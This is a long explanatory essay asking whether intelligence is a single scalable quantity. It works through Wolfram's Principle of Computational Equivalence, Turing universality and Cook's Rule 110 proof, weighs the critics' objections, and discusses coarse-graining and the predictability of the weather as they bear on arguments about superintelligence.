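# Is intelligence one scalable quantity or found in many systems, and what follows for superintelligence?

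## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People who expect or fear one usually assume that an agent can have much more intelligence than humans do. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who created Mathematica, doubts this, for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of building such a machine.

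In February 2016, a Reddit user asked Stephen Wolfram for his thoughts about the singularity, a supposed future point at which technology starts to advance faster than people can control. Wolfram (2016), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, replied that if his Principle of Computational Equivalence is right, a great many things have "intelligence", in largely equivalent form, and that this makes "superintelligence" less plausible (the quotation marks are his). He stopped there to leave time for other questions, adding only that the most practical singularity for our species would be effective human immortality. His argument is therefore one sentence long, and it concludes that superintelligence is less plausible, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible.

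Wolfram stated the principle long before the answer, in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. It says that almost all processes that are not obviously simple correspond to computations of equivalent sophistication. Wolfram holds that there is essentially one highest level of sophistication and that nearly everything not obviously simple has reached it, so storms would not rank far below mathematicians. He therefore calls us "computationally no more capable than cellular automata with very simple rules". In its plainest form, a cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that change colour step by step under one fixed rule. Wolfram Science, the book's website, gives the example of an ordinary piece of rock, in which the motion of the electrons may, in a fundamental sense, amount to no less than the workings of some future device built to carry out human thought.

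In the same Reddit answer, Wolfram credits the phrase "intelligence explosion" to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose view is close to the opposite of Wolfram's. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection), but he was wrong. His argument requires that intelligence can increase beyond the human level and then further beyond the first machine's level. Otherwise the series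 stops after a step or two.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the definition of superintelligence now in general use, the one in the opening sentence above, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wilks (2019) quotes a second wording of Bostrom's, about intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and explains why the many domains have to be there: computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. (Bostrom also distinguishes minds that are faster, minds made of many smaller minds, and minds that are better in quality.)

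*Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, grades machine intelligence by performance. Within one domain a machine may be subhuman, about as good as most humans, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a wide margin) or optimal (nobody could do better). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition allows for optimal performance because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly and a superintelligence could only draw. The gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance is called the headroom, which is zero in noughts and crosses.

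### What a universal machine is

Wolfram's use of "equivalent" comes from a branch of mathematics that began in the 1930s, where the word has an exact meaning. An algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method, is a procedure a person could follow by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions: the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four, but an instruction such as "Think of a good opening line" fails because it requires ingenuity.

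Alan Turing wanted to show that no general method could decide, for every statement of a certain logical system, whether it is provable (the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem). To prove this, he had to define precisely what a method is. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. What the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind", and Turing argued that only finitely many symbols and states of mind matter. Any sum, however elaborate, then breaks down into small steps, such as changing a symbol or looking at a nearby square.

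A Turing machine is this person with everything inessential removed. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers. The machine represents a number *n* as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so 3 is 1111, 4 is 11111, and the tape for 3 + 4 starts as 1111011111. The machine erases the leftmost 1, then moves right to the 0 between the numbers and changes it to a 1, which leaves nine ones in a row. It then returns to the left end and erases another 1. The remaining eight ones represent 7. The machine can add any two numbers this way with four working states and six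 rules, none of which refers to addition.

That machine can only add. Turing next noticed that a table of rules is a finite piece of text, so one machine's rules can be written on another machine's tape. He replaced the states and symbols with strings of letters, and the letters with digits, which gave every machine its own number. His machine for printing 010101… endlessly has a 47-digit number.

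The universal machine's tape has two regions. One holds the rules of the machine to be imitated, and the other holds a series of snapshots of that machine, each recording its tape, its state and the position of its head. The universal machine takes the state and scanned symbol from the latest snapshot, finds the rule that matches them, and writes a new snapshot with the changes that rule prescribes. It then repeats the process. It can reproduce the behaviour of any Turing machine just by looking up, comparing and copying symbols. A system is universal if, suitably set up and given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Ordinary computers are universal except that their memory is finite.

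Imitating another machine takes extra work, here called overhead. Someone has to encode the machine's rules and put them on the tape. Then, for each step it imitates, the universal machine must search the rules and make a fresh copy of the snapshot. In Turing's design the head carries symbols across one at a time, so copying a snapshot of *n* symbols takes at least about *n*² moves. The theory deliberately ignores this overhead and assumes unlimited tape and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A smaller example is the truth-table test, which checks a logical formula by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. The table has 2ⁿ lines for *n* variables, or about 10³⁰ lines for 100 variables. A computer that filled in a billion lines every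 second would need about forty trillion years to finish.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever an effective method can do. It can't be proved in the ordinary sense, because "effective method" is an informal idea. Turing conceded that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". But there is good evidence for it. The American logician Alonzo Church had independently proposed a very different definition from Turing's, based on repeated substitution in formulas, and Turing showed that the two pick out exactly the same functions. Later definitions have kept picking out those functions too. Universality is a threshold that some weaker devices don't reach. For example, course notes from the University of Toronto observe that a finite automaton, which has internal states but no tape to write on, is not universal.

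Even a universal Turing machine cannot compute everything. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, no other effective method can either.

The Church-Turing thesis and Wolfram's principle are easily confused, but they make different claims. Church and Turing proposed an upper limit on what a human clerk could work out by rote. Wolfram claims that almost every process that is not obviously simple, including those in nature, reaches that limit, so one can accept the thesis and reject the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some modern versions of the thesis, which extend it to physics or to the mind, are "at best very distant relatives" of the original.

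### Three things called intelligence

Wolfram compares rocks, automata and people by their computational sophistication, the range of computations a system can carry out, regardless of time, resources or usefulness. On this measure, a 1980s home computer equals a modern data centre if it has as much memory and time as it needs. If the Church–Turing thesis holds for everything that computes, no system can be more sophisticated than a universal one.

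Good and Bostrom have performance in mind, meaning how well a system achieves stated goals with limited time, memory and information. Performance is always relative to a task, and it can be higher or lower than a system's sophistication would suggest. A pocket calculator that can't be programmed is not universal, yet it multiplies faster and more reliably than any human. Two universal computers running different programs may be equally sophisticated, even though one solves in a second a problem that the other would not finish in a year.

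The word has a third use, in remarks such as "dolphins are more intelligent than sheep" or in talk of a person's IQ, where it means a common score, a single number that summarises how systems do across many different tasks. Calculating such a number requires deciding which tasks count and for how much. Suppose system A scores 90 on one task and 30 on another, while B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If the second task counts double, B leads by 57 to 50, although neither system has changed. One system leads under any weighting only if it is ahead on every task. Bostrom's definition, with its "virtually all domains", comes close to requiring this, so a superintelligence in his sense could exist even if no common score made sense for the animals and machines below it.

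### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, Wolfram's sentence of 2016 becomes something like this:

1. Almost all systems that are not simple are computationally equivalent.
2. Intelligence is computational sophistication.
3. So intelligence is widespread, and roughly equal wherever it occurs.
4. So little room is left for a vastly superior kind.

Step 1 is the principle. The Reddit answer leaves out step 2, but its argument depends on it, because a claim about computation implies nothing about intelligence unless something connects the two. Wolfram makes that connection in the notes to the book, where he writes that the laws of physics show, even at the smallest scales, the sophistication "that we normally associate with intelligence". He adds the condition "at least with a broad interpretation of intelligence". Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

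Step 4 can mean two things. It may mean that no intellect will ever belong to a higher class of computing system than we do. Good and Bostrom could accept that, since neither of their arguments requires a higher class. Or it may mean that no intellect will ever outperform us by a very wide margin, which contradicts them directly. This second meaning follows from step 3 only if equal sophistication limits how far performance can differ. Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility might provide such a limit. It holds that the outcome of some processes cannot in general be found faster than by running them step by step. For those processes, a superior intellect would have no shortcut.

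The nine cases bear on different steps.

| Case | Step | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 110, a cellular automaton | 1 | Whether a very simple rule can be universal, and with how much overhead |
| The weather | 4 | How far irreducibility limits prediction, and what shortcuts remain |
| Chess | 4 | How far apart in play two computationally equivalent systems can be |
| Small programs in competition | 4 | Whether larger programs beat smaller ones, and by how much |
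| Slime moulds and flatworms | 2, 3 | Whether problem solving without a brain is intelligence in the same sense as ours |
| Brains of different sizes | 3, 4 | What additional neurons do for performance |
| The Legg–Hutter measure | 2 | A rival definition, which makes intelligence a single number |
| Language models | 3 | Whether abilities rise together closely enough for a common score, and so for talk of "equal" or "more" |
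| The Wolfram–Yudkowsky conversation | 4 | Whether the conclusion, if true, would make AI any less dangerous |

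## Rule 110: a simple program that can compute anything computable

Wolfram's claim that almost everything is computationally equivalent is hard to believe unless simple programs can be universal. His best evidence that they can is Rule 110, a cellular automaton whose whole program is eight binary digits.

The row of cells is endless, and each cell is either black (1) or white (0). All the cells change at once, and each cell's new colour depends on its own old colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule needs eight entries.

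| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the bottom line, 01101110, which is 110 in binary. There are 2⁸ = 256 rules of this kind. Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is.

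The first rows are easy to work out by hand from a single black cell:

```
Row 0           1
Row 1          11
Row 2         111
Row 3        1101
Row 4       11111
Row 5      110001
Row 6     1110011
Row 7    11010111
Row 8   111111101
```

In the step from row 2 to row 3, 111 becomes 1101. The middle cell has two black neighbours and turns white, the two end cells stay black, and the white cell just left of the group turns black because its right neighbour is black. The left edge moves outward by one cell at every step because 001 gives 1, and the right edge never moves because 100 gives 0. After a few hundred rows, the picture is full of white triangles of many sizes, in no evident order.

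### From a Turing machine to a row of cells

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal. Matthew Cook proved it while assisting Wolfram with research for *A New Kind of Science*. Cook had the basic construction in 1994, but *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, the paper containing his proof, came out only in 2004, after Wolfram's book. Cook used two intermediate systems, each cruder than a Turing machine and easier to imitate, rather than building a Turing machine directly out of cells.

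The first step down is a tag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front, and adds to the end a string determined only by that first symbol. Suppose it deletes two symbols each time and has three rules: for A add BC, for B add A, for C add AAA. Starting from AAA, it produces ABC, CBC, CAAA and then AAAAA. The system has turned three As into five, which is the result of tripling 3, adding 1 and halving. This is a step of the 3*x* + 1 problem, the unsolved question of whether every positive whole number reaches 1 if one keeps halving the even numbers and tripling and adding 1 to the odd ones. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) mentions this tag system, due to Liesbeth De Mol, as one that would run nicely in Rule 110.

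Cook invented the next system, the cyclic tag system, for the proof. Its string contains only Ys and Ns, and its program is a list of strings that it goes through in order, over and over. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its own string. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current string from the list to the end of its own, and if it was an N, it adds nothing. It then moves on to the next string in the list.

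That is enough to imitate a tag system. If A is written as YNN, B as NYN and C as NNY, the list has six entries: the codes for BC, A and AAA, followed by three empty strings. The input AAA becomes YNNYNNYNN. The first Y coincides with the first entry, so the system adds the code for BC. The next two symbols are Ns, which add nothing. The Y of the second A coincides with an empty entry, so it adds nothing either. After six steps, the system has removed two As and added BC, as the tag system would, and the list is back at its beginning.

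The last stage uses the behaviour of Rule 110 itself. The rule has a repeating background pattern, which Cook calls the ether, and small disturbances, called gliders, that keep their shape as they move through it or stand still. Two gliders that meet may pass through each other or turn into something else, depending on the spacing between them. Spacing also carries the information, since the objects that stand for different symbols can consist of the same four structures set at different distances, according to Wolfram Science's *The rule 110 cellular automaton*.

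Cook's starting row has the cyclic tag system's string of Ys and Ns in the middle. To the right, groups of gliders encoding the system's list repeat endlessly and travel left. Other groups of gliders, which he calls ossifiers, come from the left at wide intervals.

1. A group at the head of the next list entry, the leader, hits the first symbol of the string and destroys it. If the symbol was a Y, the collision produces an "acceptor", and if it was an N, a "rejector".
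2. The rest of the list entry arrives. An acceptor turns it into moving symbols, while a rejector deletes it.
3. Any moving symbols travel left through the remaining string and leave it unchanged.
4. At the far end they meet an ossifier, which fixes them in place as new symbols of the string.

Most of the proof consists of checking that the distances are always correct. The 1994 design at first contained an error in these distances. One equation had an odd number on one side and an even number on the other, so no adjustment could make them equal. Cook found and fixed the error within weeks. Richard (2008) gave a second proof, using a formal theory of particles and collisions that avoids much of the case-by-case checking.

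If the imitated Turing machine halts, the list stops supplying new symbols, an ossifier eventually hits the string, and the collision releases a new kind of glider, which contains the fourteen cells 01101001101000. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt, so none can determine whether an arbitrary starting row will ever produce those fourteen cells.

### What the imitation costs

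For years, the known way to simulate a Turing machine in Rule 110 was extremely slow because it relied on a tag system. As a tag system works through its string, it can't tell which symbols are next to each other. The standard method, which Cocke and Minsky published in 1964, therefore stores the Turing machine's tape as two counts. The number of copies of one symbol encodes everything left of the head, and the number of copies of another encodes everything right of it. Twenty binary squares can hold any number up to about a million, so storing them may take a million copies, and each further square doubles that. The time grows with the length of the string, so the simulation slows down exponentially as the Turing machine uses more tape.

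Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, reduced the simulation time to a polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the original running time. In Cook's version of their method, the main difficulty is finding the next square to the right of the head. The system crosses out every second candidate, then every second one of those left, and so on until only the correct one remains. For 1,024 squares, this takes ten rounds of four passes each. The string can store the squares one by one instead of as a giant count.

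*Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) describes some tiny Turing machines that work by imitating Rule 110. To reproduce *t* steps of another machine, they need on the order of *t*⁴(log *t*)² steps. Ignoring constant factors, reproducing a thousand steps takes about a hundred trillion, or a little over a day at a billion steps per second. If the time grew exponentially, as 2ᵗ, it would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. Much of the slowdown comes from keeping the machines so simple. Neary (2008), who studied this trade-off between size and speed in his thesis, describes somewhat larger machines that imitate others directly in time of order *t*², or about a million steps for the same task.

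Neary and Woods also proved that predicting Rule 110 is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, which lends some support to computational irreducibility.

### The work in the starting row

Rule 110 computes something useful only after someone has prepared its first row, so a critic may wonder how much of the computing happens in that preparation. The logician Joost Joosten (2012), in *Complexity fits the fittest*, gives the condition for universality as C⁻¹(Π(C(*x*))) = Θ(*x*), where Θ is the process to imitate, *x* is its input, Π is the universal system, and C is the code that translates the input for Π. In other words, one encodes the input, runs Π and decodes the result. Joosten requires the code to be easy. Without that requirement the definition would be worthless, because the code could work out the answer in advance, and even a system that did nothing would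 count as universal.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes the best-known complaint of this kind in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002). He accepts Cook's proof but objects that one has to encode the Turing machine "in an extremely complicated way", a problem shared by all the tiny universal machines known at the time. For him the real question is whether an extremely short program can solve a problem people care about, such as matrix multiplication, given its input in a standard form. If not, he argues, Wolfram has merely replaced a hopeless search among programs with a hopeless search among encodings.

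Rule 110 does the computation itself, because Cook's encoding translates the Turing machine without running it. He shows that, with suitable precautions, the translation takes polynomial time and yields a description of polynomial size. The description consists of a finite middle part and two finite patterns, one repeating forever to the left and the other to the right. Aaronson's review objected that the simulations then known needed exponential slowdown. Neary and Woods removed that objection four years later, but his question about short programs and standard inputs is still open.

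Cook's proof shows only that Rule 110 is weakly universal, the term computer scientists use for a system that needs the repeating patterns in its starting state. An ordinary Turing machine needs none, since its tape starts blank except for its input. According to Esolang's wiki entry *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal from a finite start. Cook's proof does not apply to the picture that grows from one black cell, however intricate it is.

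In May 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof or refutation of his suspicion that a certain Turing machine with two states and three colours (symbols) is universal. That October he declared that Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, had won. Smith's starting tape is infinite and, unlike Cook's, doesn't settle into repetition. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, publicly objected that the same reasoning would make a linear bounded automaton universal. This is a Turing machine confined to the stretch of tape its input occupies, and it is provably weaker than a universal one. Smith replied that somebody would have to restart such an automaton by hand for every longer stretch, whereas his machine restarts itself. Whether the two-state machine counts as universal depends on how much a starting tape may contain, and the theory has no single agreed rule about that. In *P vs. NP and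 the Difficulty of Computation*, an essay of January 2026, Wolfram qualifies the claim, calling the machine universal "at least with appropriate (infinite) initial conditions".

### The principle, taken apart

The last chapter of *A New Kind of Science* builds on results like Cook's to propose the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computationally equivalent. The principle makes claims about the upper limit of computation, how often systems reach it, and how few systems fall between the obviously simple ones and that limit. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

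According to Wolfram, universal computation is the upper limit on what any system in nature can compute. His evidence is that one kind of system after another has turned out to be capable of the same computations and no more. *On the necessity of complexity* (Joosten, 2018) points out that Wolfram's principle implies the Church–Turing thesis, and that each new way of computing tests the thesis again. DNA and quantum computing have not overturned it. Quantum computers may be much faster at some problems, but they don't compute any new functions. Theoretical designs exist for machines that would exceed the limit, but they rest on strong assumptions and look impossible to build. Most computer scientists would probably accept this part of Wolfram's principle.

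Wolfram reports finding universality in cellular automata, Turing machines, register machines and practically every other kind of system in his book. He admits that this is only a first step, because it shows that each kind has some universal members, while the principle requires most of the complicated ones to be universal. Cook's proof covers only four of the 256 elementary rules: Rule 110 and the three versions of it made by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. Aaronson doesn't object to the idea that universality is widespread and needs no deliberate engineering, but he considers it the conventional wisdom of theoretical computer science.

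The claim that almost nothing lies between simple and universal is the boldest of the three, and the argument about superintelligence depends on it most. If there were many levels below universality, systems that are not simple could still differ greatly in what they can compute. Wolfram has not proved this claim. His evidence is decades of looking at small programs, whose behaviour seems to be either plainly regular or as complicated as behaviour gets, plus cases such as Rule 110 where the complicated kind turned out to be universal.

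### Systems in between

Mathematicians know that the in-between region isn't empty. The result concerns sets of whole numbers. A set is decidable if a program can determine whether any given number belongs to it. It is computably enumerable if a program can list its members, even if no program can identify all the numbers that don't belong. If we number all Turing machines, the numbers of those that halt form a computably enumerable set, because a program can run the machines in parallel and list each one as it stops. The set is undecidable because no program can identify all the machines that never halt. It is also universal, because any question about membership in a computably enumerable set can be translated into a question about halting. The logician Emil Post asked whether some computably enumerable set is undecidable but less informative than the halting set.

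It took twelve years to show that the answer is yes. Logicians call these intermediate levels of difficulty intermediate degrees, and they form a rich structure. The usual construction builds a set number by number to satisfy an infinite list of requirements, and when two requirements conflict, the one higher on the list takes priority. The computer scientist Klaus Sutner constructed cellular automata, the kind of system Wolfram studies, for which deciding whether one pattern ever leads to another has intermediate difficulty.

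Joosten defends the principle by arguing that these examples are artificial, since every known intermediate set was built specifically to be one. He adds that the process that generates such a set usually shows universal complexity in other respects, even if its final output doesn't. Consistent with this defence, Sutner later found that the standard construction does not yield an intermediate process if an observer may look at the process as it runs, so an example in that stricter sense would need another method.

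The word "almost" therefore keeps the principle from being refuted outright. But Joosten concedes that "artificial" is a judgement about what mathematicians happen to run into. He suggests that human minds may have evolved to handle simple processes and universal ones, and may overlook whatever lies between. That would explain the missing examples, but it rather weakens the principle. He cites reverse mathematics, which measures how strong the assumptions behind well-known theorems have to be. Almost all important theorems fall into one of five classes, which might reflect the structure of mathematics or just the kind of theorem that people find interesting.

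Joosten also suggests a cause for the gap in nature, by analogy with natural selection. He argues that processes compete for space, matter and time, and that universal processes should tend to survive because they can imitate their rivals and so exploit them. He calls this argument heuristic, which seems right, since the ability to imitate a rival is not much of an advantage if the imitation takes a trillion times as long. He also notes that simplicity returns at larger scales. The cells of a tree may carry out universal processes, but one would hardly call the tree itself a universal computer.

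His definition of "intermediate" deliberately covers only undecidable problems. It leaves out the large differences among decidable problems, some of which provably need exponential time while others need very little. The gap that the principle describes exists only if we ignore the computing resources that problems require.

### "Almost all" and "obviously simple"

The principle has no exact meaning until somebody says how to count processes and how to recognise an obviously simple one. Wolfram grants that the general statement may seem vague. He expects particular applications to sharpen it, and he guesses that any version open to ordinary mathematical proof will tend to be "largely irrelevant to the true Principle of Computational Equivalence". This is worrying, because it allows him to dismiss an unwelcome theorem as being about something else. Joosten is more relaxed, and compares the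 principle to the second law of thermodynamics, which is useful even though it also holds only for "almost all" processes, in systems that are never perfectly isolated. The comparison is generous, because physicists can calculate how improbable a violation of the second law is, while nobody can yet do the same for an exception to Wolfram's principle.

Judging by eye whether a process is simple can also be misleading. For his 2026 essay, Wolfram ran every Turing machine with two colours and up to three states, and many with four. Each machine starts with a whole number in binary on its tape and halts when the head moves to the right of where it started. One three-state machine halts after a modest number of steps on every input up to 41 but never halts on 42. Another halts on every input up to 150 but runs forever on 151. Someone who tested only the smaller inputs would have wrongly concluded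 that both machines always halt.

The essay's figures give a rough check on how common universality is among very small machines. There are 2,985,984 machines with three states and two colours, and all of them settle into predictable behaviour when started on a blank tape. There are equally many with two states and three colours, and Wolfram singles out fourteen of these, about five in a million, for behaviour that does not settle down. They are the prize machine and its near-duplicates. These counts don't contradict the principle, because it concerns only machines that are not obviously simple, and the prize machine did turn out to be universal, if one accepts its starting tape. But because the other thirteen are so similar to it, they provide only one test of the principle's claim about "almost all" such machines.

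In October 2026, *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) made universality look easier to achieve. It combines three elementary rules, 36, 37 and 5, each of which soon freezes or oscillates when run alone. It assigns them to the cells in turn, so that every third cell follows the same rule. If the blocks 100 and 000 stand for Rule 110's white and black cells, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. The overhead is a factor of three in space and three in time, which is small by the standards of this subject. The mixture also doesn't need a carefully prepared starting row, since between 91 and 100 per cent of runs from random rows above a certain length settled into Rule 110's behaviour.

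This supports the view that simple parts can add up to a universal computer, but it is weaker evidence about rocks and storms. First, a random row that follows Rule 110 does not contain Cook's gliders in their proper places, so it runs no particular program. Second, the behaviour is sensitive to noise. Noronha estimates that a stretch of *L* blocks stays in step only if the chance of a random flip, per cell and per step, is below about 0.16/*L*². For a thousand blocks, that limit is about one in six million, and electrons in a warm rock are disturbed much more than that.

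### The same function at different costs

Wolfram's January essay takes its title from P versus NP, the most famous open question about how long computations must take. The question is whether every problem that a machine could solve in polynomial time by always guessing right can also be solved in polynomial time without guessing. Wolfram doesn't settle it, and he doubts that an ordinary mathematical proof ever will. But his census of small machines includes figures on computing time, which computational equivalence doesn't account for.

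The simplest examples involve the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Of the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colours, 299 compute it. Given the number 127, the fastest halts after one step and the slowest after 509. The slow machines run through every pattern they can make on the tape before returning to the original input, and their worst-case time roughly doubles with each extra binary digit of input. All 299 machines are equal in the sense relevant to the principle because they compute the same function.

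A larger machine can sometimes compute the same function much faster. One function that adds a small, regularly repeating amount to its input takes exponential time on the only kind of three-state machine that computes it. Among the 4,294,967,296 machines with four states, 2,220 compute the same function, and one of them never needs more than seven steps on long inputs. But no four-state machine is substantially faster at computing the function of three-state machine 600720, which takes 315,391 steps on the input 34 and returns a 346-digit number. Wolfram expects such cases to become more common as machines grow, but machines with at most four states are a small sample to extrapolate from.

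The census also bears on Aaronson's 2002 question about short programs with standard inputs. When the input is a plain binary number, seventeen of the two-state machines add 1. Fourteen three-state machines add 2, and none adds 3. None of the more than four billion machines with up to four states doubles or squares its input, though both are basic arithmetic. The prize machine, with two states and three colours, can in theory do all of these calculations, but only if someone first translates the numbers into an infinite and intricate starting tape.

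Universality determines which functions a system can compute given unlimited time, memory and preparation, but not how long the computation takes. *Emergent Models*, a 2026 paper on training systems of this type, treats universality as necessary for computing arbitrary functions, but as no indication of whether a system is efficient or can learn. Universality also doesn't give a system a purpose. Rule 110 applies the same eight entries whether its first row encodes a proof, a payroll or random noise, and whoever writes that row decides what the computation is for.

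## The weather: prediction and its limits

Wolfram counts the weather as a computer, even though nobody sets its initial state or decides what it should compute. In a 2017 interview with the science writer John Horgan, he defended the old saying that the weather has a mind of its own, arguing that its fluid dynamics is just as sophisticated as something like a brain.

Wolfram's reason is the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to *The weather*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*, almost all the variation in temperature, pressure, wind and humidity follows from fairly simple rules of fluid behavior, with complications such as water changing phase and the shape of the land. The resulting weather is not obviously simple, so if the principle holds, its computation is as sophisticated as a brain's. Cook proved that Rule 110 reaches this level, but nobody has proved it for the atmosphere.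 Fifteen years after the book, Wolfram conceded that the principle might not be true, and that Rule 30, an automaton whose pattern looks random, might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane or his own brain.

### Why a predictor cannot jump ahead

Wolfram derives computational irreducibility from the principle, most fully in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024). He argues that to know what a system will do without running it, a predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system. But the predictor, whether a person or an AI, is also computing, and according to the principle its computations are no more sophisticated than the system's. So it cannot in general reach the answer with less computation than the system uses.

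The conclusion looks right for universal systems, but it doesn't follow from equivalence alone. Wolfram's own census of small Turing machines showed that machines that compute the same function can differ greatly in speed. So a predictor can be much faster than the system it predicts without being more sophisticated.

Universality provides a better argument against a general shortcut. Suppose a shortcut could compress a million steps of a universal system into a few dozen, whatever the starting state. Any program can run on that system, so encoding a program as a starting state and applying the shortcut would speed up every program in the same way. If the encoding and overhead are modest, this contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s. The theorem states that with substantially more time, a Turing machine can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve with less.

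This rules out a shortcut that always works, but not shortcuts that work from some starting states or for some questions. It also concerns the number of steps, not the time they take, so a fast computer can stay ahead of a slow one running the same program without any shortcut. And it covers only systems that are universal. According to the essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), irreducibility in any given natural system is an empirical expectation, not a theorem.

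Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many aspects that people can work out with limited effort. He calls these pockets of reducibility, and thinks science mostly takes place inside them. For example, a short formula gives the pressure of a gas, although no short formula gives the path of each molecule.

Some of Wolfram's admirers leave out the pockets of reducibility. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker, who calls himself a disciple of Wolfram, takes irreducibility to mean that no interesting natural process has a shortcut, and concludes, "Weather prediction is never going to work." But short-range forecasts do work, so either the weather is less irreducible than Rucker believes or the things people want to know about it lie in those pockets.

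### Simpler rules at a larger scale

A forecaster rarely needs to know everything. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that irreducibility rules out prediction only if infinite precision is required. Physical models are usually correct only down to a certain resolution anyway. To see how much this matters, they looked for lower-resolution versions of all 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 110. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

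Coarse-graining means describing a system in larger units and throwing away the detail inside them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells and run the rule for *N* steps on every possible pattern of three neighbouring blocks. This gives an update rule for whole blocks, with no information lost.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns each block a single new colour. Different blocks may get the same colour, and this is where detail disappears.
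3. Check every case. If two trios of blocks look the same in the new colours, their results must look the same too. If any pair fails, discard the projection and try another.

A projection that passes gives a new, coarser automaton that is exact. Running the old rule for *N* steps and then projecting gives the same row as projecting first and then running the new rule for one step. In symbols, P(*f*ᴺᵗ(*a*)) = *g*ᵗ(P(*a*)), where *a* is the starting row, *f* the old rule, *g* the new one, P the projection and *t* the number of coarse steps.

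With blocks of four cells, there are 2¹⁶ − 2 = 65,534 ways to paint the sixteen possible blocks black and white, excluding the two that make every block the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every such projection for blocks of up to four cells, and also searched for projections onto more colours that lose as little information as possible. They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The sixteen failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether there is a deep reason for these failures, but suspect that they ran out of computing power.

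Rule 146 is an example of a system with a pocket of reducibility. It produces a seemingly random pattern, of the kind that Wolfram expects to be irreducible. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all its cells are black, the resulting rule is Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily and disappear.

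Under Rule 146, one can check by hand that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever the pattern around it. Someone who wants to predict only the solid stretches can do so by subtraction.

The result is less impressive for Rule 110, the only elementary rule proved universal. The pattern 01010 can appear only in its first row. If a block of five cells is black when it contains this pattern and white otherwise, the coarse version turns white after one step and stays white. This is a correct prediction about a universal system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that it is trivial. They got a better result from Albert and Culik's fourteen-colour universal automaton, whose rule table leaves some entries unspecified. When they filled these entries so that the cell keeps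 its colour, they found a four-colour coarse version in which no cell ever changes. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest.

The count of 240 somewhat overstates how predictable these rules are. Some of the coarse versions tell us almost nothing, and nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. On the other hand, Israeli and Goldenfeld required exactness, while a weather forecast only needs to be roughly right.

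They also suggest why large scales should be simpler. For blocks of four cells, the update table has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits, yet the original rule's eight bits generate all of it. The larger the blocks, the more orderly the table is for its size. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. Experiments on thousands of random rules support this conjecture, but they have not proved it. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since it concerns detail that physicists seldom ask about.

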